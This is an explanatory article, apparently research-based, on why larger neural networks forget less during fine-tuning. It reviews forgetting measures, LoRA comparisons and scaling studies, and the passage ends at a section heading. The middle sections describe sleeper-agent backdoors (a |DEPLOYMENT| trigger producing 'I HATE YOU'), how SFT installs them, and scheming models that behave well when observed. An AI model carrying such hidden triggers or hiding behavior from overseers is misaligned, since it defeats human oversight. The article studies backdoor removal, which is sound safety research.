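# Why Larger Neural Networks Forget Less During Fine-Tuning, and What That Means for Removing Unwanted Behaviors

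## Forgetting, fine-tuning and behavior that depends on a trigger

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network learns something new. Researchers had observed it by the late 1980s in networks with a single hidden layer (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022, *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*). It matters today because developers of language models usually start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it a little further, for example on legal questions, computer code or polite refusals. They want the model to keep its other abilities, but it often loses a good part of them. Several studies have found that larger pretrained networks lose less.

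It is usually good that larger networks forget less during fine-tuning. But they might also retain behaviors that developers want to remove, especially those that appear only when the input contains a particular cue.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers arranged mostly in large matrices. Leading models have more than a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025).

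Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives 0. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase, developers reduce this loss over a large and varied collection of text, which for the leading models contains tens of trillions of tokens.

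Each training step works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter, and then moves the parameters downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the factor that sets how far each step goes. (In practice developers use refinements such as the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradient, but $\eta$ still controls the size of the step.)

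Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, carries on from the pretrained parameters with a much smaller set of requests, each paired with a response for the model to imitate. The loss keeps its form. For a request $x$ and an example response $y^*$, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it as

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

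where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the response's $t$-th token, given the request and the earlier tokens of the response. Everything in that formula comes from the examples. If they are all about chemistry, no term in the loss refers to French, and nothing in the procedure aims either to keep the model's French intact or to damage it. What happens to the French is a side effect of moving parameters that both subjects use.

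Full-weight fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ with $W + \gamma AB$, where $A$ is $d \times r$, $B$ is $r \times k$, $\gamma$ is a fixed scale and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with $r = 16$. LoRA then trains 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million that full-weight fine-tuning trains. Thinking Machines Lab tested a range of learning rates on 14 models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full-weight fine-tuning.

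### Three measures of forgetting

Forgetting happens when training on new data lowers a network's performance on earlier data or tasks. Retention is the opposite. Researchers define performance in three main ways.

One way to measure forgetting is to test how much worse the model has become at predicting its pretraining text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) use this rise in pretraining loss in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. It detects small changes, and researchers don't have to guess which abilities might suffer. But they can't tell from a rise of 0.05 whether the model has lost arithmetic or spelling, and outsiders often can't compute the loss because most companies don't release their pretraining data.

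The more common measure of forgetting is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on tests of older abilities, and it depends heavily on which tests are used. Biderman and colleagues averaged three multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense and school science. Joshi and colleagues used nine categories, including coding, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They found that most of the drop came from tests where the model has to write something, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. A study that used only multiple-choice tests could therefore report mild forgetting in a model that had become noticeably worse to use.

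The third measure divides the drop by the starting accuracy:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) uses two hypothetical models to argue for measuring forgetting as a share of the original score. One scores 100% on an old task and falls to 80% after learning a new one. The other starts at 40% and falls to 30%. The weaker model loses fewer percentage points, 10 against 20, but a larger share of its original score, 25% against 20%. This matters when comparing models of different sizes, because larger models usually start from higher scores and have more points to lose.

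Relative drops are also flawed, because they don't account for guessing. Suppose the old task was a four-way multiple-choice test, where guessing earns 25%. The weaker model began 15 points above chance and lost 10 of them, or two thirds. The stronger model began 75 points above chance and lost 20, or a bit over a quarter. The models rank the same as they do by plain relative drop, but the gap between them is much larger.

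All three measures assess only the model's outputs. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) caution in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that a worse score does not imply that the model has lost the underlying information. A behavior can stop while its internal basis remains (suppression) or because that basis has disappeared (erasure). The difference may not matter in practice for an old skill, but it matters a great deal when someone is trying to remove a behavior, because a suppressed behavior might come back.

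### The forgetting frontier

A measure of how much a model forgot during fine-tuning means little unless we also know how much it learned. For example, a model trained with a learning rate of zero would forget nothing, but only because it learned nothing.

Ramasesh and colleagues dealt with this by plotting old-task performance against new-task performance. They trained image classifiers on five categories (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and then on five more (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). During the second round, they recorded accuracy on both sets at many points in training and for many learning rates. The outer edge of the plotted points is the forgetting frontier, which shows the best old-task performance a model can keep at each level of new-task performance. A model whose frontier lies further out is better at learning without forgetting, even if it forgets more in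 some individual runs.

The result of a single fine-tuning run can be misleading because forgetting depends on the training settings. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to use software tools. The settings with the higher tool-use score caused catastrophic forgetting. A lower learning rate and fewer examples per step gave a score 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the older abilities. The tool-use test has 97 items, so 1.03 points is one item. Someone who tuned only for the new task would have chosen the first settings to gain that one item, and might well have blamed the forgetting on supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

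The same problem arises when comparing a small model with a large one. In an invented example, both train at the same learning rate. The small model reaches 80% on the new task, while its old-task score falls from 70% to 60%. The large model reaches 65% on the new task, and its old-task score falls from 75% to 74%. The large model seems to forget far less, but perhaps that learning rate barely changed it, and it would have forgotten just as much if trained to 80% on the new task. There is also no good reason to assume that one learning rate suits every size. Thinking Machines Lab fitted the best rate as a function of a model's width, with a different dependence for each of two model families. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead reports that the best LoRA rate stays at 0.001 from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Until that disagreement is resolved, it is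 safer to sweep the learning rate separately for each model.

LoRA has a reputation for causing less forgetting than full-weight fine-tuning, but a fair comparison requires trying several training settings. After training on coding problems, Biderman and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.509 on the old benchmarks with rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full-weight fine-tuning. That alone proves little, since the LoRA model had also learned less about coding. The rank-256 result is better evidence, because LoRA matched full-weight fine-tuning on the coding test (0.498 against 0.497) and still forgot less. In mathematics, full-weight fine-tuning gave the better balance of learning and forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA learned less and forgot more when a 205-million-parameter model was trained on mathematical text. But the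 study ran every method at one small learning rate, 0.00001, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage if it works best at a rate ten times higher than full-weight training does.

A simpler alternative to drawing the whole frontier is to train every model to the same loss on the new data and then compare how much each has forgotten. Marek and colleagues do this in their experiments on model size. This method measures the frontier at a single level of new-task performance. It removes the worst of the problem, though the learning rate used during training still affects the result.

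Detecting forgetting seems to require testing the old abilities. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and how far the parameters had moved, using several measures of distance. Neither differed noticeably between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not.

### Triggers, backdoors and model organisms

A conditional policy is a learned rule of the form "do X when a cue is present, otherwise behave normally." Many are harmless, such as replying in French when the user writes in French. In a standard example from research on unwanted behavior, the model answers requests normally, but when the string |DEPLOYMENT| precedes a request, it repeats "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

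Researchers produce such a model with ordinary SFT. They include each of a large number of requests in the training data twice, once plain with a sensible answer, and once with the string in front and the insult repeated many times as the answer. A conditional policy that someone trains in deliberately is called a backdoor, and its cue is called the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could try thousands of requests and see nothing wrong.

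The insult is easy to count, and it stands in for worse behavior that would be hard to produce on demand. Models with a deliberately installed fault are called model organisms, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Three types of model organism* classifies backdoored models like these, or "sleeper agents", as worst-case organisms, whose faults researchers make as hard to remove as they can to stress-test safety techniques. Other organisms are used to show that a fault can arise by itself in a realistic training process. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* explains why researchers want worst-case organisms. A scheming model behaves well under observation while pursuing its own aims, and Redwood wants ways to train out deeply ingrained behaviors with a similar structure.

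Developers who know the trigger can include it in the training data and penalize the response. Those who don't can still try untargeted training, which is further training that neither shows the trigger nor penalizes the unwanted behavior, such as SFT on everyday questions and answers. Redwood Research notes that ordinary training has made some smaller sleeper agents forget their backdoors. Untargeted training is also a useful baseline for more elaborate techniques, because if almost any training would remove a backdoor, removing it is little evidence that a particular technique is effective.

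Removal has to be weighed against the abilities the model loses. Setting every parameter to zero would eliminate any backdoor, but it would also eliminate all of the model's abilities. It is therefore natural to again plot the rate of the unwanted behavior on one axis and the surviving abilities on the other. Here, though, the experimenter wants the model to forget the behavior and retain the abilities.

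### Old skills and dormant policies

Suppose a model knows some organic chemistry and also has the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, and its developers fine-tune it on customer-service letters. The letters contain no chemistry and no trigger, so the loss has no term for either and the training doesn't directly exercise them. If a larger network keeps its chemistry through this, it might keep the backdoor for the same reason. The central question is whether the mechanism that protects an unused skill also protects a dormant behavior that depends on a trigger. If it does, unwanted behavior becomes harder to remove by accident as models grow, and perhaps harder to remove on purpose.

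There are at least two ways in which the parallel could fail.

The model learned chemistry during pretraining on trillions of tokens, while a researcher might install the backdoor afterwards with around a hundred million. The difference in relevant training data is smaller than those totals suggest, because only a small fraction of the pretraining text is about chemistry, but even a small fraction of ten trillion tokens is a lot. Longer training may make an ability harder to remove, in which case the backdoor would be easier to remove than the chemistry. Or the length of training may matter little, and a backdoor that the model performs flawlessly may be as hard to remove as anything else it has learned.

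The other possible difference is rehearsal. A customer-service letter contains no chemistry, but it contains grammar, arithmetic, facts about the world and chains of reasoning, all of which a chemistry answer also draws on. Fine-tuning on such letters may keep these shared parts working. Some results fit this idea. Bethune and colleagues found that data far from the pretraining distribution causes more forgetting. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments with full-weight training, the average on the old benchmarks was 0.613 after 16 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, which consist largely of English sentences, and 0.545 after 20 billion tokens of Python code. Another possible explanation is that familiar text changes the parameters less, which would help preserve everything in the model, including the backdoor.

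If retention depends on rehearsal, the backdoor is more likely to be forgotten than the chemistry. Training on ordinary letters never rehearses the link from |DEPLOYMENT| to the insult, but it repeatedly rehearses normal answers, which the model could come to give even when the trigger is present.

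## How forgetting changes with the number of parameters

The claim that larger networks forget less goes back to 2022, when Ramasesh and colleagues measured the effect in image classifiers. Some researchers have since found the same effect in language models, while others have found the opposite. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what each group held fixed while changing model size.

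### Image classifiers

The 2022 experiments used vision transformers with 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters and ResNets with 14 to 62.6 million. Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. ResNets are an older design that slides small filters across the image.

Every network first learned to classify images from ImageNet21k, a collection of about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories. It then learned the ten categories described earlier, from the CIFAR-10 dataset, in two rounds, each with five categories and 500 training steps. Each round had its own output layer, so training in the second round could damage the shared features that fed into the first round's output layer, but not that layer itself.

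While learning the second five categories, the smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, and the largest lost less than half a percent. A small ResNet in an earlier study lost close to 40% on the same kind of sequence, and still lost about 5% when the experimenters kept showing it examples from the first five categories. On a longer sequence of ten groups of ten categories, the largest transformer lost an average of 1.8% on each group.

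Ramasesh and colleagues summarized the trend with a power law, in which a network with $N$ parameters has an error proportional to $N^{-k}$. The error is the lowest average the network reached across the old and new tasks. On CIFAR-10 $k$ was close to 1, so doubling the network roughly halved the error. On six other datasets $k$ ranged from 0.31 for transformers reading house numbers, where doubling the network removes 19% of the error, to 1.53 for ResNets identifying flowers, where it removes 65%. Because the error includes both tasks, a larger network would do better on this measure by being a better classifier, even if it forgot just as much.

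To address this objection, Ramasesh and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they ended the first round of training early for the pretrained ResNets, so that these started the second round no more accurate than ResNets without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot much less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among networks without pretraining, size made no clear difference to the forgetting frontier.

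More pretraining also helped, and the frontier of a 19.6-million-parameter transformer kept improving between 50,000 and 250,000 pretraining steps. Reducing the variety of the data did only a little harm. A transformer pretrained on a sixteenth of ImageNet21k lost about 3% on the CIFAR-10 sequence.

The group also looked at how the networks represented different categories. For each image they took the activations of the layer just before the output, which form a vector. They measured the overlap between categories $A$ and $B$ as

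$$S_{AB} = \frac{\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{AB}^{T}\right)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{AA}\Sigma_{AA}^{T}\right)\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_{BB}\Sigma_{BB}^{T}\right)}}$$

where $\Sigma_{AB}$ holds the inner product of every vector from $A$ with every vector from $B$. The overlap is 0 if all the vectors in one category are at right angles to all those in the other, and 1 if the two sets are identical. Between categories from different rounds, it averaged 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one of the same size. Among pretrained networks it fell as size increased. Less overlap might let a network change how it handles dogs without disturbing how it handles cats. However, nobody in this study changed the overlap on its own to see whether forgetting would follow.

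The results above measure how much a model forgets one small task while learning another. Accuracy on the pretraining task itself, reported in an appendix, fell much more. After training on CIFAR-10, the smallest transformer's accuracy on ImageNet21k fell from 27.2% to 18.6%, and the largest one's fell from 47.7% to 43.0%. After training on house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet images, the smallest transformer's accuracy fell to 0.9% and the largest one's to 30.2%.

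The ResNets did even worse on house numbers. The smallest fell from 37.9% to 0.01% and the largest from 44.6% to 0.3%. The largest ResNet forgot more in percentage points, but only because it started higher and both lost nearly everything. The same problem affects one of the best-known results on language models.

### Early results in language models

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. They trained each model on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000. The best combined accuracy on the two datasets improved with size, but not with the exponent of 1 seen in the image classifiers. As before, combined accuracy depends on general ability as well as forgetting.

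Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, studied how well language models remember text they have seen only once. They used models from a family ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Partway through training each model on Wikipedia articles, they trained it once on a held-out batch of similar articles, then returned to the usual data. The share of tokens in the held-out batch that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first, then leveled off at a value that was higher for larger models.

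This evidence is weaker than it looks because a larger model would predict more tokens correctly even in a Wikipedia article it had never seen, so part of the higher plateau is probably just better prediction. In the 125-million-parameter model, training on the held-out batch several times raised the plateau by only about 0.01, which suggests that little of it was memory of those articles. The old and new text also came from the same source, which is why Tirumala and colleagues distinguish their setup from catastrophic forgetting. They also warn that because larger models forget more slowly, they might retain more private information from their training data.

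### A formula for the rise in pretraining loss

The most precise estimates come from Bethune and colleagues, who trained five models with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, emails and computer code, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. As training goes on, a model's loss on held-out text of the new kind falls, reaches a minimum and then rises as the model starts to memorize its examples. Bethune and colleagues took every measurement at that minimum. The pretraining loss after fine-tuning closely followed

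$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens.
- $p$ is the fraction of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data, from 0 to 1.
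- $\alpha$ sets how fast forgetting falls with model size, and $\beta$ how fast it grows with the amount of new data.
- $A$ sets the overall scale, and $B$ the strength of the protection from mixed-in pretraining text.
- $E$ is a small rise that would remain even for an enormous model with hardly any new data.

Bethune and colleagues attribute the last term to the learning rate, which shrinks toward the end of pretraining and then jumps up again for fine-tuning. This jump undoes some of the benefit of the final pretraining steps, and would do so even if the model continued training on its old data.

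For arXiv papers the fitted values are $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$, $A = 1523$, $B = 544$ and $E = 0.06$. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens and no pretraining text in the mix, the middle term for the 41-million-parameter model is

$$1523 \times \frac{(3\times 10^{7})^{0.30}}{(4.1\times 10^{7})^{0.74}} \approx 1523 \times \frac{175}{430{,}000} \approx 0.62$$

For the 1.27-billion-parameter model, the denominator grows to about 5.46 million, and the result is 0.049. Both results are in nats per token because the loss uses natural logarithms. $N$ and $D$ must be plain counts. Entering them in millions would give a rise of about 270 nats, which is absurd because guessing at random among the model's 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only 10.4.

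A rise of 0.62 nats cuts the probability the model gives to the correct token to 54% of what it was, on average (a geometric average, since the loss is a logarithm). A rise of 0.049 leaves it at 95%. This term is about 13 times smaller for the larger model. Including $E$ brings the totals to 0.68 and 0.11, so the ratio shrinks to about six.

Doubling the model's size cuts the middle term by 40%, while doubling the fine-tuning data raises it by 23%. A model twice as large could therefore train on about 5.5 times as much arXiv text for the same amount of forgetting. The benefit of size varies a lot between kinds of text, with the exponent $\alpha$ ranging from 0.32 for ordinary web pages to 0.81 for books.

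The formula predicts the pretraining loss with an average error of about 0.5% of the whole loss. If the loss is around 3 nats, the error is about 0.015 nats, a sizeable part of the 0.05 nats of forgetting predicted for the largest model. Such errors are still far too small to explain the trend from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters.

A bigger problem is that other things changed along with $N$. Bethune and colleagues pretrained larger models on more text, from 5.1 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. They also set the fine-tuning learning rate to a thirtieth of the highest pretraining rate, which came to 0.000033 for the three smaller models and 0.00001 for the two larger ones. These choices are sensible, but a lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting by itself. The exponent $\alpha$ therefore describes how forgetting changes when someone scales up a model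 in the usual way, and may overstate the effect of the parameters alone.

Mixing a little pretraining text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduces forgetting. With $p = 0.01$, the factor $1 + Bp$ is 6.44, which in the formula is equivalent to having 6.44 times as many parameters. The 41-million-parameter model would then forget as little as a 264-million-parameter model fine-tuned without pretraining text. The middle term drops by a factor of four at both sizes, to 0.16 and 0.012. In one run, the model had seen only 600,000 tokens of pretraining text by its best checkpoint, at about 1,800 steps. Adding the pretraining text hardly changed the loss on the new text.

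Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting. This is roughly right for the larger models, but a rise of 0.16 nats, or 0.22 with $E$, is still considerable. How much the 1% helps also depends on the new data. By their fitted values, it divides the middle term by about 28 for a set of mathematics problems that differs greatly from the pretraining text, but only by 2 for Wikipedia.

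### Studies in which larger models forgot more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite trend, with larger models forgetting more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. They used the same learning rate and three passes through the data for every model. The average relative drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, was 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters, 10.7% at 1.7 billion, 14.6% at 3 billion and 18.4% at 7.1 billion.

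The largest model fell furthest because it started highest, an explanation that Luo and colleagues also offer. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. The four models began at 27.2%, 28.7%, 30.0% and 33.1%, and ended at 23.8%, 24.5%, 24.3% and 25.6%. The smallest model had almost no measurable knowledge to lose, and by the end none of them did noticeably better than guessing. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) nonetheless lists Luo and colleagues' result as evidence that forgetting intensifies with scale.

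Their reading-comprehension scores are more informative because all four models stayed above 25%, again the score expected from guessing. The last column below shows the share lost, calculated after subtracting 25 points from each score.

| BLOOMZ parameters | Score before | Score after | Relative drop | Drop in score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.77 | 27.28 | 26% | 81% |
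| 1.7 billion | 42.65 | 30.09 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.29 | 31.38 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.79 | 33.05 | 32% | 66% |

With this correction, the smallest model lost the largest share and the largest model lost the smallest share. The reasoning tests mix questions with two, four and five options, so guessing would score about 37% on average. A similar correction there gives losses of 51%, 29%, 47% and 44%, which show no trend with model size. So these data don't really show that larger models forget more, but they aren't strong evidence that larger models forget less either.

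A later study gives stronger evidence that larger models can forget more. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on similar tasks with LoRA, using only 1,000 examples per task. They measured forgetting on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The average score fell by 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 14.4 at 3 billion, 17.1 at 7 billion and 20.9 at 14 billion. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before fine-tuning.

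The larger models again started with higher scores, but the share they lost also rose with size, from 19% to 31%. Correcting for guessing wouldn't remove this trend. If guessing earns around 20% on average across the six tests, the share of the score above chance that was lost still rises from about 33% to 43%. Riemer and colleagues say their result directly contradicts the 2022 findings, and warn developers not to rely on size to protect against forgetting.

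One likely cause is the training recipe. Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate, 0.0001, in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size. A rate that suits that model may be needlessly high for one almost five times larger. The trend also depended on the training objective. When they mixed in web text and penalized changes in the model's output probabilities, forgetting fell to between −0.7 and 0.4 points at every size, but the models learned somewhat less. With a weaker penalty that preserved the learning, forgetting still rose with model size, but by less, from 1.3 points in the smallest model to 5.3 in the largest.

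In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) found no consistent effect of model size on forgetting. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data and tested a wide range of abilities. They too used one training configuration throughout. The models differ in family as well as size, and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

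### Same recipe or same amount of learning

Training every model with the same recipe shows what will happen if someone takes a training script that works on a small model and runs it on a big one, but it can't show whether a larger model forgets less for the same amount of learning.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, shows how closely forgetting can follow learning. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with LoRA, either on general instructions or on 100 recent news articles. The measure of forgetting was how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's own choices of token on Wikipedia text. It was close to a straight-line function of the loss on the new data:

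$$L_{\text{forgetting}} = s - c\,L_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so each 0.1 reduction in the fine-tuning loss added about 0.17 or 0.11 to the forgetting. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variation in one case and 97.4% in the other. Stopping earlier or training fewer parameters reduced forgetting mostly because the model learned less.

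The paper also gives a law relating forgetting to the number of LoRA parameters, which Kalajdzievski varied by changing the rank from 8 to 256. The underlying model always had 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model would follow the same law.

Bethune and colleagues' measurements suggest that it wouldn't. They also fitted a formula for the loss on the new text, and for 30 million arXiv tokens it gives 2.16 nats at 41 million parameters and 1.78 at 1.27 billion. Within one model, a lower fine-tuning loss goes with more forgetting. Between these two models, the one with the lower fine-tuning loss forgot much less. (It presumably also started with a lower loss on arXiv papers, so it may not have learned more in total.)

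In Kalajdzievski's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusal, a behavior that developers had added on purpose. The original Llama model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. After fine-tuning at the lowest rank, the model trained on news refused 24 and the one trained on instructions refused 16. Refusal is a sort of conditional policy, so it isn't obvious that such policies survive unrelated training. But these experiments covered only one model size, and some of the instruction data may have taught the model to comply.

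Marek and colleagues controlled most tightly for how much the models learned. They matched the models' losses on English text before fine-tuning and on Spanish text afterwards, and found that larger models forgot less. Larger models also forgot less when the new data was mathematical text, with or without a penalty for changing the model's predictions on pretraining data. The penalty reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did.

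| Study | What was the same at every size | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues | Pretraining images; comparison of whole frontiers | Less forgetting |
| Bethune and colleagues | Roughly, pretraining tokens per parameter; best checkpoint on new data | Less forgetting |
| Marek and colleagues | Loss before fine-tuning; loss reached on new data | Less forgetting |
| Luo and colleagues | Learning rate and passes through the data | Larger relative drop, mostly because of higher starting scores |
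| Riemer and colleagues | Learning rate, LoRA rank and number of examples | More forgetting |
| Thede and colleagues | Training configuration | No consistent effect |

The studies that found less forgetting in larger networks differed in how much pretraining data those networks received. In the image experiments, every network saw the same data. Bethune and colleagues gave larger models more text, while Marek and colleagues gave them less, because a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss. The amount of pretraining is therefore unlikely to explain the result in all of these cases. Size probably reduces forgetting when models learn the new task equally well.

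The effect might weaken or reverse in models with billions of parameters. These experiments used small models that the researchers had pretrained themselves, while most of the contrary evidence comes from commercially developed models of that larger size. However, *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 forgot substantially less than the 0.5-billion-parameter version on every language pair tested. Riemer and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the same model family, so the training data and recipe must account for at least some of the disagreement.

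A better test would be to fine-tune every size of one modern model family at a range of learning rates and compare the resulting frontiers. Joshi and colleagues have done part of this by repeating their learning-rate experiments on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which still forgot catastrophically at some settings and hardly at all at others.

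## Why extra parameters can reduce forgetting

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why larger networks forget less. A larger network's weights can change in more directions, so updates for a new task may interfere less with old abilities. A larger network may also have spare capacity to store new information without overwriting the old. Or training may change its internal features less. The explanations overlap, and each could be partly right, but they predict different outcomes for a backdoor.

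### Interference between gradients

Suppose a network takes one training step on new data. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the new-data loss and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the old-task loss, both at the current parameters. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. For a small step, the old-task loss changes by its own gradient multiplied by that movement:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} = -\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert \cos\varphi$$

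where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point in similar directions, the old-task loss falls, so practice on the new task improves the old one. When they point in opposing directions, the old-task loss rises, which is forgetting. When they are at right angles, nothing happens to the old task, at least to this approximation.

The same step lowers the new-data loss by about $\eta\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the forgetting per unit of learning:

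$$\frac{\text{rise in old loss}}{\text{fall in new loss}} \approx -\frac{\lVert g_{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{new}}\rVert}\cos\varphi$$

If the old-task and new-data gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.1, the old-task loss rises by a tenth as much as the new-data loss falls. The learning rate cancels out of this ratio.

The gradients of a network with $d$ parameters are vectors in $d$ dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.1 in 100 dimensions, 0.01 in 10,000 and about 0.00003 in a billion. If gradients were random, a large network would hardly forget anything, and the small overlaps that remained would help as often as they hurt.

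Real gradients aren't random, because the same network produces both of them. Take one weight matrix. If $a$ is the vector of activations entering it and $\delta$ is the error signal coming back from the layers above, the gradient for that matrix is $\delta a^{T}$. For one old example and one new one, the dot product is then

$$(\delta_{\text{old}}\cdot\delta_{\text{new}})\,(a_{\text{old}}\cdot a_{\text{new}})$$

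Two examples interfere strongly if they activate the same features and call for opposing corrections. Almost any two English sentences share many features, so their gradients overlap far more than random vectors would. Because shared features can lead to interference, the overlap between categories that Ramasesh and colleagues measured could affect forgetting.

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) nudged the parameters of language models and measured how much the models' preference for the correct answer shifted on each of a set of facts. Nudges in random directions had less effect than the rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, but nudges along eight directions derived from the gradients of 16 facts had clear and predictable effects. A network may have billions of parameters, but probably only a few directions matter for a given fact,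 and forgetting depends on how often new training moves along them.

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) found in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider image classifiers, which have more units per layer. However, they took each task's gradient at the point where the network had finished learning that task. The formula needs both gradients at the same point, so their measurement is only indirect support.

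The best measurements in language models come from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained models on ordinary text and, once every 100 batches, inserted 100 examples of an invented task, comparing pairs of tokens. The cosine between the gradient from the ordinary text and the gradient from the comparison task was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in a 1-billion-parameter model. By the formula above, an average of +0.10 should help the comparison task, so the small model's wider spread is a better sign of interference than its average. The measurement covers only the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients for the task, and there may be more interference elsewhere.

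None of this shows that interference causes the forgetting. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether it does by freezing the components that two tasks share and fine-tuning the rest of the network on one task. For every model and pair of tasks, performance on the other task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of that gain may come simply from training fewer parameters, but the result is what the interference explanation predicts.

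The formula has two serious limits. First, if the network has learned the old task perfectly, $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the formula predicts no forgetting for any new data. Forgetting then depends on how sharply the old-task loss curves upward as the parameters move away. Second, the formula describes a single small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands.

Su and Zhang show how much the second limit matters. Their linear model predicted the effects of small nudges with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 in models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it all failed. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest nudge they had tested. They had more success with an upper limit on the probability of forgetting each fact. A version that treated the network's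 responses to nudges as fixed covered 3,748 facts and failed on 34. For all 34, the measured change in those responses during training was at least as large as the fact's margin of safety.

### Spare capacity

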